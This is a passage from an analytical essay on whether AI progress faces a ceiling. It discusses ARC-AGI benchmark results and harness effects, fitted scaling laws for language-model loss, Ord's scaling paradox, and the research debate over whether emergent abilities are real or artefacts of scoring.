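In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger tested something closer to Chollet's own remedy, a solver that searches for short programs and contains no neural network. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks using 30 seconds of CPU time per task. The neural network that won the 2025 contest had scored 24% on the private tasks, and Case and Danger say that combining the two raised the contest score to 31.53%. So program search did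 add something to a small neural network, although commercial LLMs were by then scoring above 90% at much greater expense.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with simple games that have no instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, work out the goal and reach it. Human testers solved all 135 games. The best AI model scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation's revised figures the next month put the best score at 0.5%.

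These scores are not the share of games solved. At launch, the foundation compared the number of actions a model took on each level with the number taken by the second-best of ten first-time human players:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

The score cannot go above 100%, and later levels count for more. A model that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets 1% for that level, which penalises solving a game by trial and error. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. So 0.5% was a very poor score, though a typical person would also fall well short of 100%.

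The table shows how quickly scores rose. All of these results come from the foundation's standard setup.

| When ARC Prize reported the score | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026, as revised in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

In July, Alberto pointed out in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that Sol had scored about 20 times as high as GPT-5.5, which came out three months earlier. He thought a simple extrapolation would have models mastering the test by the end of the year.

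Astra also scored 99.9% in September, but under different conditions. A model plays these games through a harness, which is software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that the model's developer designed. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the record of the game when that record gets too long, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

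TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% in the same harness. TNW also notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to "none", well above its best score in the standard harness. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

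OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much memory mattered. The harness used for Sol threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, and once the record of a game grew too long, it also deleted the oldest part. The model had to work out the game again at each step from only its past moves and short notes. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it produced to about a sixth.

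These results support Byrnes's view that a system has to build on what it has already worked out. They also weaken the case that fixed parameters impose a low ceiling, because Astra learned almost all of the games using only text it carried from one move to the next. But each game is short compared with a year in a job, so the results don't show that, over longer periods, text can replace lasting changes to the model.

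The games are also relevant to LeCun's argument. Astra kept compact notes on where objects were, how they interacted and the sequence of actions it would take. ARC Prize describes these notes as symbolic world models. An LLM can evidently work out how some unfamiliar worlds behave by acting in them. But these worlds are grids with fixed rules, so the results are only weak evidence about how well an LLM would handle real objects.

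ARC Prize admits it was wrong to expect that AI would need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. In the Provider Adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by late November 2026. The company's published graphs for it covered other tests, according to a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). He found that the model could solve extremely hard problems but often misjudged what the user wanted. An ARC-AGI game has a single goal that the player can discover, so a high score may not carry over to work with a less definite goal.

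### Scale or new methods

Sceptics can reply that these gains came from new methods, and that making the old models bigger would not have produced them. The history of ARC-AGI-1 is their best evidence. Four years of enlarging models and improving their training raised the score by about five percentage points. Then a model that reasoned before answering raised it by more than 70 points. The harness results also support the sceptics, because changing what Astra could remember added 37 points without adding any parameters.

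Developers may also have trained their models for this kind of test. Anthropic built Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games, although nobody has shown that it did. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below the older model in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Chollet's theory predicts this kind of failure, though the evidence comes from only one game.

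Human knowledge built into the harness can also produce high scores. On the public games, a harness built with as much human knowledge as possible scored 95.3% in April 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Such knowledge doesn't transfer well. The Decoder reports that in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness designed for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

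Official scores exclude harnesses of that kind. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet says that general memory settings are fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the test. Astra's 99.9% therefore can't be dismissed as the result of human knowledge built into the harness. The rise to 62.7% in the standard harness is even harder to explain that way. The Decoder reports that the ARC Prize team attributed Opus 5's earlier lead to better reasoning.

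None of this shows how much scale contributed, because the developers have not published enough about how they trained these models, or how much compute they used, for outsiders to separate the effects of size, data, reinforcement learning and other changes. It remains plausible that larger models trained only to predict text would not have solved ARC-AGI, but the broader claim that systems built around LLMs cannot adapt to new problems looks much weaker than it did in 2024.

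Sceptics need to say which claim they are making, because crediting any success to new methods can make their view impossible to refute. Suppose someone says that current methods cannot pass a certain test. They take it as evidence of a ceiling if every model fails, but say that the developer must have used a new method if one passes. No result could count against them unless they had said beforehand which changes would make a method new. Whether reinforcement learning is such a change is debatable, but the answer can't depend on how well the model scored. Believers can make the same mistake by calling every improvement "scaling" after it works.

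When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. After announcing the results of its 2025 contest, ARC Prize had said on its website that new ideas were "still needed". In its analysis of Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize calls the model a "step-function change" and meaningful progress towards generalisation.

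ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it said at the launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Passing a test of one ability doesn't show that a system has all the others. The foundation is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI can improve itself. A sceptic who wanted to use the next test as evidence of a ceiling could predict, before its release, that no model of any size trained with today's combination of pre-training and reinforcement learning will pass a stated score within two years.

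## The view that returns shrink without a known ceiling

The main evidence that returns shrink without a known ceiling comes from scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's loss to its parameters, training data or compute.

### Loss and compute

The best-known early scaling laws for language models come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The team, mostly from OpenAI, trained transformers, the type of network that LLMs use, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the training sets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. When the number of parameters stayed the same, the shape of the network barely affected the loss, even if the ratio of its width to its depth changed by a factor of 40.

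Scale mattered much more. With the best model size for each amount of compute, the loss followed the formula

L = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C is the compute and C₀ is a constant of about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. This is a power law, which means that multiplying the compute by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same amount. Doubling the compute cuts the loss by 3.4%, and a tenfold increase cuts it by 11%. The formula fitted the results over a hundred-millionfold range of compute.

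Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for parameters and data. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by 5% if there is plenty of data, and doubling the data cuts it by 6% if the model is large enough to use it.

### A formula with a floor

The 2020 formula cannot hold forever, because it implies that enough compute would bring the loss as close to zero as anyone liked. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a floor. Working at DeepMind, they trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the formula

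L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training. A and B set how large those losses are, while α and β set how quickly they shrink.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked the fit without the original data, which they recovered for 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph. The original constants fitted these points badly. The DeepMind team confirmed that this was because its curve-fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made it stop before it found the best fit. The published values also contained rounding errors large enough to matter.

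| Constant | Meaning | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.82 (0.03) |
| A | Size of the loss from limited parameters | 406 | 482 (125) |
| α | How fast more parameters reduce it | 0.34 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| B | Size of the loss from limited data | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| β | How fast more data reduces it | 0.28 | 0.366 (0.02) |

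The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer who makes the model larger has to train it on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Mid-sized models had the lowest loss at each budget, because the smallest lacked capacity and the largest had seen too little text. The researchers concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion.

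They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 200 times their largest budget in those experiments. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had used the same compute to train 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests.

Kaplan and colleagues had instead advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the disagreement to how the teams counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers the network can process, which make up a large share of a small model. When Pearce and Song left them out of the DeepMind formula and applied it to models as small as Kaplan's,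 they got almost the same advice. Although Kaplan's curves were very smooth, a counting choice that hardly matters in large models had led developers to build models that were too big for their training data.

### Two ways to halve the loss

Under Kaplan's formula, halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute (2^(1 ÷ 0.050) = 2²⁰).

The DeepMind formula needs one more step, because the answer depends on how the developer divides the compute between parameters and data. With the best split, both of the shrinking terms fall at the same rate, so the loss above the floor follows its own power law:

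L − E is proportional to C^(−γ), where γ = αβ ÷ (α + β)

The re-fitted constants give γ = 0.178, so halving the loss above the floor takes 2^(1 ÷ 0.178), or about 50, times as much compute. The original constants give γ = 0.155, which raises the figure to about 90 times.

The two figures, a million and 50, are so far apart mainly because Kaplan's formula describes the total loss, while the second calculation covers only the part above the floor, which is small in a large model. For a model of Chinchilla's size and training, the re-fitted formula gives a loss of 1.97. The floor is 1.82 of that, leaving about 0.16 to remove.

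The table starts from that model and adds compute. Its last column applies Kaplan's exponent from the same starting point. The comparison is only an illustration, since the two teams used different text and split it into tokens differently.

| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Loss above the floor | Total loss, re-fitted formula | Total loss, Kaplan's exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.157 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
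| 50 times | 0.078 | 1.90 | 1.62 |
| 2,500 times | 0.039 | 1.86 | 1.33 |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.013 | 1.83 | 0.99 |

Fifty times the compute halves the loss above the floor but lowers the total loss by only 4%. It would require a model with about 520 billion parameters and 9 trillion tokens of text. The total loss can't be halved under this formula, because the result would be well below the floor. The formula that gives the answer of 50 therefore predicts a smaller reduction in total loss than the one that gives a million.

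Leaving out the floor also makes the exponent look smaller. In a survey of published fits, *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that nearly all studies without a floor get an exponent of about 0.05. Pearce and Song fitted Kaplan's kind of formula to results simulated with the re-fitted DeepMind formula, using small models and Kaplan's way of counting. They got 0.069, much closer to Kaplan's 0.050 than to 0.178.

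### What the floor means for ability

The irreducible loss is a limit on prediction that comes from the text itself. If a story begins "My neighbour's name is", no reader can know which name comes next. The best possible predictor would give each name the right probability, but its top guess would still usually be wrong.

Such a predictor could still be extremely capable. It would have to predict the rest of a text as well as the earlier part makes possible, including the next line of a proof or the result of a calculation. This is why Patel thought that a model near the irreducible loss could automate most cognitive labour. E would be a ceiling on ability only if some ability required better prediction than is possible from the text, and nobody has shown that any ability does.

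Average loss can also hide important improvements. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the decisive step in a hard problem, and a model raises the probability it gives the right token from 1% to 90%. Its loss on that token falls from 4.6 to 0.1, but its average loss falls by only 0.00045, less than a three-hundredth of the reduction still possible for Chinchilla.

But the remaining loss may not consist of steps like that. Web text contains far more gossip, advertising and forum chat than advanced mathematics, and a model can lower its average loss by getting better at predicting any of it. Developers try to address this by choosing text that demonstrates more of the skills they want. Changing the text also changes the floor and the other constants, since they describe a particular collection of text.

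The formula does imply a limit for anyone who scales only one input. A model with 70 billion parameters could never get below a loss of about 1.90, however much text it trained on, because the loss from its limited size would remain. Someone who kept adding data to that model would see progress level off and might conclude that the method had reached its ceiling, even though a larger model could reduce the loss further.

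### Ord's scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks people have been too impressed by scaling laws. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he points out that AI has progressed very fast while the returns on each unit of compute have been very poor. He puts the training compute of GPT-2 at 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ and GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵. Each successor was clearly better than the model before it but used about 70 times as much compute. In most other fields, people would expect 70 times the resources to make a noticeable difference, and would consider a method that kept needing such increases a failure.

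Ord makes the same point about a graph that OpenAI published with its reasoning model o1. The model's accuracy on difficult mathematics problems rises in a straight line, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each gain of the same size takes several times as much compute as the one before. Computer scientists usually take exponential growth in the compute required as a sign that a method cannot solve the problem.

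Ord also rearranges Kaplan's formula to show how much compute a given accuracy requires. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy. The resources that practical algorithms need rarely grow faster than the third power. Better training algorithms reduce the compute needed at each level of accuracy, but Ord thinks they don't change the power.

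He explains the paradox by arguing that developers had a lot of room to spend more. When they discovered scaling laws, a big company could afford even a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and the possible benefits were enormous. Progress was therefore fast from year to year even though each dollar bought little improvement.

The figure of 20 depends on how one measures accuracy. Ord's measure uses the total loss, including the part that no model can remove. If accuracy instead means one divided by the removable part alone, the re-fitted formula gives a power of about 5.6. A third measure is the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gives to the right token, which rises twentyfold, from 0.25% to 5%, when the loss falls from 6 to 3. None of these numbers directly measures what a model can do. Ord is still right that the costs rise steeply, but whether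 that counts as failure depends on what the improvement is worth.

Chinchilla shows how much a small change in loss can matter. The re-fitted formula gives a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a difference of just over 1%. On MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge, Chinchilla averaged 67.5%, more than seven percentage points higher than Gopher. It did much better than Gopher in conceptual physics (67% against 49%) but worse in college mathematics (32% against 37%). The two models were also trained slightly differently, so the change in loss may not explain the whole gain.

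Kaplan and colleagues had expected something like this. They compared loss to the growth of an economy, which can look smooth while the technologies behind it change completely. They also suggested that the loss's distance above its floor is more meaningful than total loss, because even a small decrease in that distance might greatly improve quality.

Ord accepts that practical value may grow much faster than the usual measures of quality. If a slightly better model can do a job that the previous one could not, customers may pay many times as much for it. Profits from each model could then fund the next until something other than money, such as electricity or data, ran short. Small reductions in loss could therefore bring large gains in value, but showing that they do requires evidence about value, and the scaling laws describe only loss.

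Some supporters of scaling describe its returns much as Ord does. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in February 2025 that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". The sociologist MacKenzie (2026) points out in *AI's Scale* that "log" means shrinking returns. Altman's rule has no ceiling, but it goes well beyond the published scaling laws, which don't measure intelligence.

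Ord suggests that such poor returns are a reason to look for a better method. People become generally intelligent without reading the whole internet, so a more efficient way of learning must be possible. If someone found one and ran it in the data centres already built for today's models, AI could improve very suddenly. Like Byrnes, he doubts current methods but thinks progress might speed up.

### Whether the curves bend

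Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign that their curve was levelling off, but they predicted that it would. They advised spending most extra compute on larger models and little on data. At some point, their compute formula would therefore predict a lower loss than their data formula allowed. They calculated that this would happen at about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, with a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, though they said the estimate could be ten times too high or too low. They conjectured that by then a model might have learned all the reliable information in text.

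This early estimate of where the ceiling might be was probably too low. By Ord's figures, GPT-4 used more than 20 times that much compute, and it was far more capable than GPT-3. The DeepMind results suggest that the estimate failed because the contradiction came from adding data too slowly, and developers could avoid it by adding data faster.

GPT-4 also provided a direct test of extrapolation. Before its training ended, OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code. This is a good reason to trust the curve a little beyond GPT-4's compute, but it doesn't show whether the curve would hold with another 10,000 times as much.

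Hoffmann and colleagues plotted loss against compute on logarithmic axes and found that the best results lay on a slight curve instead of a straight line, so small models gave different forecasts from larger ones. Ord takes this as evidence that returns are even worse than a power law. But a floor produces the same effect, because total loss flattens out on such a graph as it gets close to E, even if the loss above the floor follows an exact power law. Although total loss falls more slowly than a power law predicts in either case, the curve doesn't show that the remaining loss has become harder to remove.

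Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for curves whose slope changes. With a single change, or "break", it is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x ÷ d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is a measure such as loss or error, and x is whatever the developer scales. However large x becomes, y can never fall below a. The constant b sets the height of the curve. The curve has a break at x = d, and f sets how gradual the break is. The gap between y and a shrinks as a power of x, with exponent c₀ well before the break and c₀ + c₁ well after it. Each additional break adds another term like the last one in the formula.

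Caballero and colleagues fitted this formula to results from smaller scales and used it to predict results at larger ones. In a comparison with four simpler formulas, it made the best predictions on 75% of the language tasks and 69% of the image-classification tasks. Unlike the simpler formulas, it could also describe performance that worsens before it improves.

With enough breaks, however, the formula can fit almost any smooth curve, so a good fit to past results shows little by itself. A break is also very hard to detect in advance. Suppose the loss above the floor has been falling with an exponent of 0.18, and a gradual break (f = 1) will eventually reduce this to 0.05. When compute is still a hundred times below the break, the loss above the floor is only 0.13% higher than it would be without the break. For a model like Chinchilla, that is a difference of 0.0002, far too small to see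 in the DeepMind graph, from which Besiroglu and colleagues could read losses only to within about 0.01. At a hundred times past the break, the loss above the floor is about 80% higher than it would be without the break.

This is a mathematical version of the propeller problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep-learning theory, treats a scaling law as a local description of the data, with a slope that can change from one range to another. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) calls extrapolations from broken scaling laws inherently uncertain, even though they have often worked.

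The constants can be unstable even without a break. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted the DeepMind formula to two sets of Wikipedia training runs that covered different combinations of model size and data. One set gave about 4.3 million for A, and the other gave 239. Very different constants can produce similar losses within the range of the experiments but different losses outside it. This instability is also a reason to be cautious about the floor, E, which nobody has observed directly. The re-fit raised E by about four standard errors using the same experiments.

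A bend in the curve would not necessarily mean a ceiling, since the loss in the example above keeps falling after the break, only more slowly. The bend could also come from training problems rather than anything basic about neural networks. Large models are difficult to train, and numerical errors, badly chosen settings or repeated text can all make a bigger model perform worse than expected. Engineers can fix some of these problems, and the loss may then return to the old curve.

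### Why loss follows a power law

A theory of why these curves exist might show where they end, as aerodynamics did for propellers. One popular explanation starts from word frequencies, which also roughly follow a power law, with a few words extremely common and most rare. If other patterns in language are like this, a model will learn the common ones first and then need more and more text to learn each rarer one. Returns would shrink as the remaining patterns got rarer, but learning would continue as long as there were more to find.

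Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, tested whether the data has to have this structure. They made a random network of about 8,000 points with about 50,000 links between them, and generated sequences by moving from each point to a randomly chosen neighbour. They then trained small transformers to predict the next point. The loss above the floor followed a power law, even though nothing in the network or the sequences did. Power laws fitted the results better than exponential curves, with average squared errors about 7 times smaller for model size and 24 times smaller for data.

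So power laws in the data can't be the whole explanation. Barkeshli and colleagues also reproduced several of the main scaling results for real language using two-layer transformers with a context of only 100 tokens. They think that understanding what sets the exponents might let researchers increase them. Larger exponents would make every later increase in compute more useful, rather than only lowering the cost of training by a fixed factor.

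The random-network experiment complicates the view that smooth scaling is a sign of progress towards general intelligence. The transformers only had to learn a table of probabilities, yet they improved along the same kind of curve as language models do. A model that reached the floor on loss would know the whole network and could do nothing else, so in this case the floor is also a ceiling on ability. Human writing contains vastly more, but the same reasoning applies. A model's abilities at the floor would depend on what can be learned from its data, which is the question LeCun raised about text and the physical world.

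### What the laboratories know

The companies that train the largest models have much better evidence than anyone else about whether the curves are bending. OpenAI published a graph of its GPT-4 forecast but not the constants in the formula, and it measured the loss on a private codebase. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* had to recover the data points by using software to find the circles on the graph before it could fit its own curves.

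The detailed public fits come from models far smaller than those of 2026. The largest of DeepMind's nine compute budgets was about a seven-thousandth of Ord's figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. To look for a bend in the curve among 2026 models, outsiders would need the losses of several recent models on the same text, and each model's size, training data and compute. Without these, they have to rely on tests of ability.

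The companies' plans to invest enormous sums in data centres also don't show whether their private curves still look good. MacKenzie points out that a company might keep investing despite shrinking returns if it thought that the best model, even by a small margin, would take most of the market. It might also hope that a small improvement would suddenly produce a large change in what its models can do.

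## The view that scale brings sudden new abilities

A company may keep enlarging its models in the hope of gaining abilities that its smaller models showed no sign of. Scores on a test of such an ability stay at the level of guessing through several increases in size, then rise sharply, which is the opposite of a plateau. Many researchers call these abilities emergent. Others think most of them develop gradually and only look sudden because of how the tests award points.

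### Abilities that appear with size

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the definition that most of the debate uses. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it just by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected published results for several model families, including GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. In most of the tests, the prompt contained a few worked examples, and the model had to answer a new question without further training.

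The table gives three of their cases.

| Test | Models that did no better than guessing | Models that did clearly better |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers | GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters | GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters (2 × 10²² FLOP) |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects | Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer (10²² FLOP) | Models with 70 to 280 billion parameters (3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP) |
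| Word in Context, on the meanings of words | The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models (up to about 5 × 10²³ FLOP) | PaLM with 540 billion parameters (2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP) |

Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word means the same thing in two sentences, is the most relevant test to the propeller analogy. When GPT-3 failed it, the model's developers suspected the cause was that GPT-3 reads text only from left to right, and they suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Their explanation was sensible, but PaLM later succeeded with the same left-to-right design. Its largest version, which was larger than GPT-3 and used about ten times the compute of the next largest PaLM model, scored better than guessing. A score that stays flat over a wide range of sizes is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling.

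The abilities in the table can appear at different scales in different models. LaMDA needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 before it could do the arithmetic. PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than guessing on 14 tasks where LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues thought better training data and differences in design might explain this. One team found that training a model to follow instructions helped only at 68 billion parameters or more, but another soon got similar results with 11 billion.

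The 14 tasks came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers. It also included dozens of tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance, and Wei and colleagues called these prime candidates for future emergence. That prediction is hard to test unless someone says how large a model would be enough, because any model that fails might simply be too small. Emergent abilities are also compatible with a ceiling. Wei and colleagues accepted that some abilities might never appear, especially on tasks very unlike the training data, and that others might appear and then level off.

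### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, and the test gives a point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting the point is p¹⁰.

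| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Some tests mark an answer correct only if every token is right. On ten-token answers, a model that improves from 0.5 to 0.8 accuracy per token makes three fewer errors per answer on average, but its score rises by only about 11 percentage points. When its accuracy then rises from 0.8 to 0.99, it makes about two fewer errors per answer, and its score rises by about 80 points. The ability seems to appear suddenly when only the scores are reported, even though the number of wrong tokens falls steadily.

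A short test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model with slight ability can appear to have none. A model with a true score of 0.1% has an 82% chance of getting every question wrong on a 200-question test.

If sudden jumps in ability come from how tasks are scored, loss can follow a single smooth power law throughout. Caballero and colleagues' formula instead describes a sudden improvement as a break in the curve. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some jumps could come from real breaks and others from the scoring.

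They tested their explanation in three ways. The first used four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they required the whole answer to be right, scores for answers of four or five digits jumped as the models grew. When they scored the same answers by edit distance, the number of token additions, deletions or changes needed to correct each one, performance improved steadily with model size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model got more answers right than it would by chance.

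For the second test, they looked at which scoring methods had produced the claimed jumps on BIG-Bench. Only four of the 39 measures had produced any. Two all-or-nothing measures accounted for more than 92% of the jumps: whether the answer exactly matched the correct one, and whether the model gave the highest probability to the right option in a multiple-choice question. BIG-Bench often scored a task in several ways, which makes the percentage more meaningful than it would be if most tasks used only those two measures.

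The researchers also rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives and the truth, and the jumps they examined disappeared.

In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created new jumps in networks that process images. Larger networks reproduced small photographs with steadily lower error, but when the researchers counted only the photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar result by requiring a network to identify several handwritten characters correctly in a row. These experiments show that the scoring method can create a jump, but not that it created the jumps seen in language models.

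They also warned that searching through so many results will turn up some jumps by chance. BIG-Bench had at least 220 tasks, about 40 measures per task and about 10 families of models. They estimated about a million combinations, but their figures multiply to about 88,000, which is still enough for some striking curves to appear by chance.

The explanation works less well for multiple choice than for long answers. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 24% to the right option and 26% to a wrong one. Raising the right option to 27% changes the score on that question from 0 to 1. But a test averages many questions, and the overall score jumps only if the right option becomes the most probable on many of them at about the same model size.

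Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that as small models grew, they gave more probability to the right answers even while their scores stayed close to guessing. They still thought scoring was at best a partial explanation, because many of the jumps occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a long exact answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some of the published examples of emergent abilities in language models seemed to be mirages, but they did not rule out such abilities. Schaeffer put it more strongly to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, saying the mirage existed only because of the choice of metric. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

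### Jumps that survive finer scoring

The argument about emergence combines three questions that can have different answers: whether a model's ability really changes abruptly, whether anyone could have predicted the change, and whether it matters to people who use the model. For example, a change may be gradual and predictable when measured token by token and still make a useless product useful.

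Some of the best evidence on whether the change is real comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and compared the models' pre-training loss with their scores on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, even if one was much larger and the other had trained on more text.

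On eight of the sets, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, the models did no better than guessing until their loss reached about 2.2, then began to improve. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese. The team thought they were harder, since the other sets covered skills such as reading comprehension and common sense.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with continuous measures. The probability that the models gave to the right option also started to improve only at a loss of about 2.2. The Brier score, where lower is better, fell earlier, but this did not mean that the models were learning the answers. A model that knows nothing about a question with four options does best by giving each of them 25%. Its Brier score is then

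(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

Before the threshold, the models did no better than this. They became less confident in wrong answers but no better at finding the right ones. This could also explain some of the smooth curves that Schaeffer and colleagues found for LaMDA, since a falling Brier score doesn't by itself show that a model is learning a task.

The figure of 2.2 applies only to this training text and this way of dividing it into tokens, so it can't be compared with Chinchilla's loss of 1.97. Although the improvement began fairly suddenly at the threshold, scores then rose gradually. Du and colleagues warn that larger models may not have any new thresholds to cross.

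Chance can also produce abrupt differences between models. Training starts from random parameters and usually uses the text in random order, so two models of the same size trained on the same data can turn out differently. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They repeated this 200 times for each model size, with a different random start each time.

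At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers well and one that couldn't. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. If the chance of success were 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing sizes, a researcher who trained one model of each size might well see two failures followed by three successes, and conclude that the ability appears at the third size. Someone who trained a hundred of each would see the success rate rise steadily, with no sudden jump at any size. Still, each model either has the ability or lacks it, so the difference between a failed model and a successful one is real.

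The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, scoring each answer by the loss on its worst token. They also found one abrupt threshold, at three layers. Models with fewer layers never learned to add the longer numbers, while some runs with three layers succeeded. Success then became more likely only gradually as the models grew, and most runs did not succeed until the models were well past that size.

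Repeating the experiment with full-sized language models would cost too much, so the team took trained Qwen2.5 models, reset their last attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained them again on news stories mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the text, the runs with the 500-million-parameter model again fell into two groups. One group scored close to zero, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. All the runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about 25% or higher.

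This result is less impressive than it sounds. The main difference between the groups was whether the models named one of MMLU's four options at all, and a model that fails to do so can score below 25%. The sudden improvement was therefore mainly in following the test's format, rather than in knowledge of subjects such as history or law.

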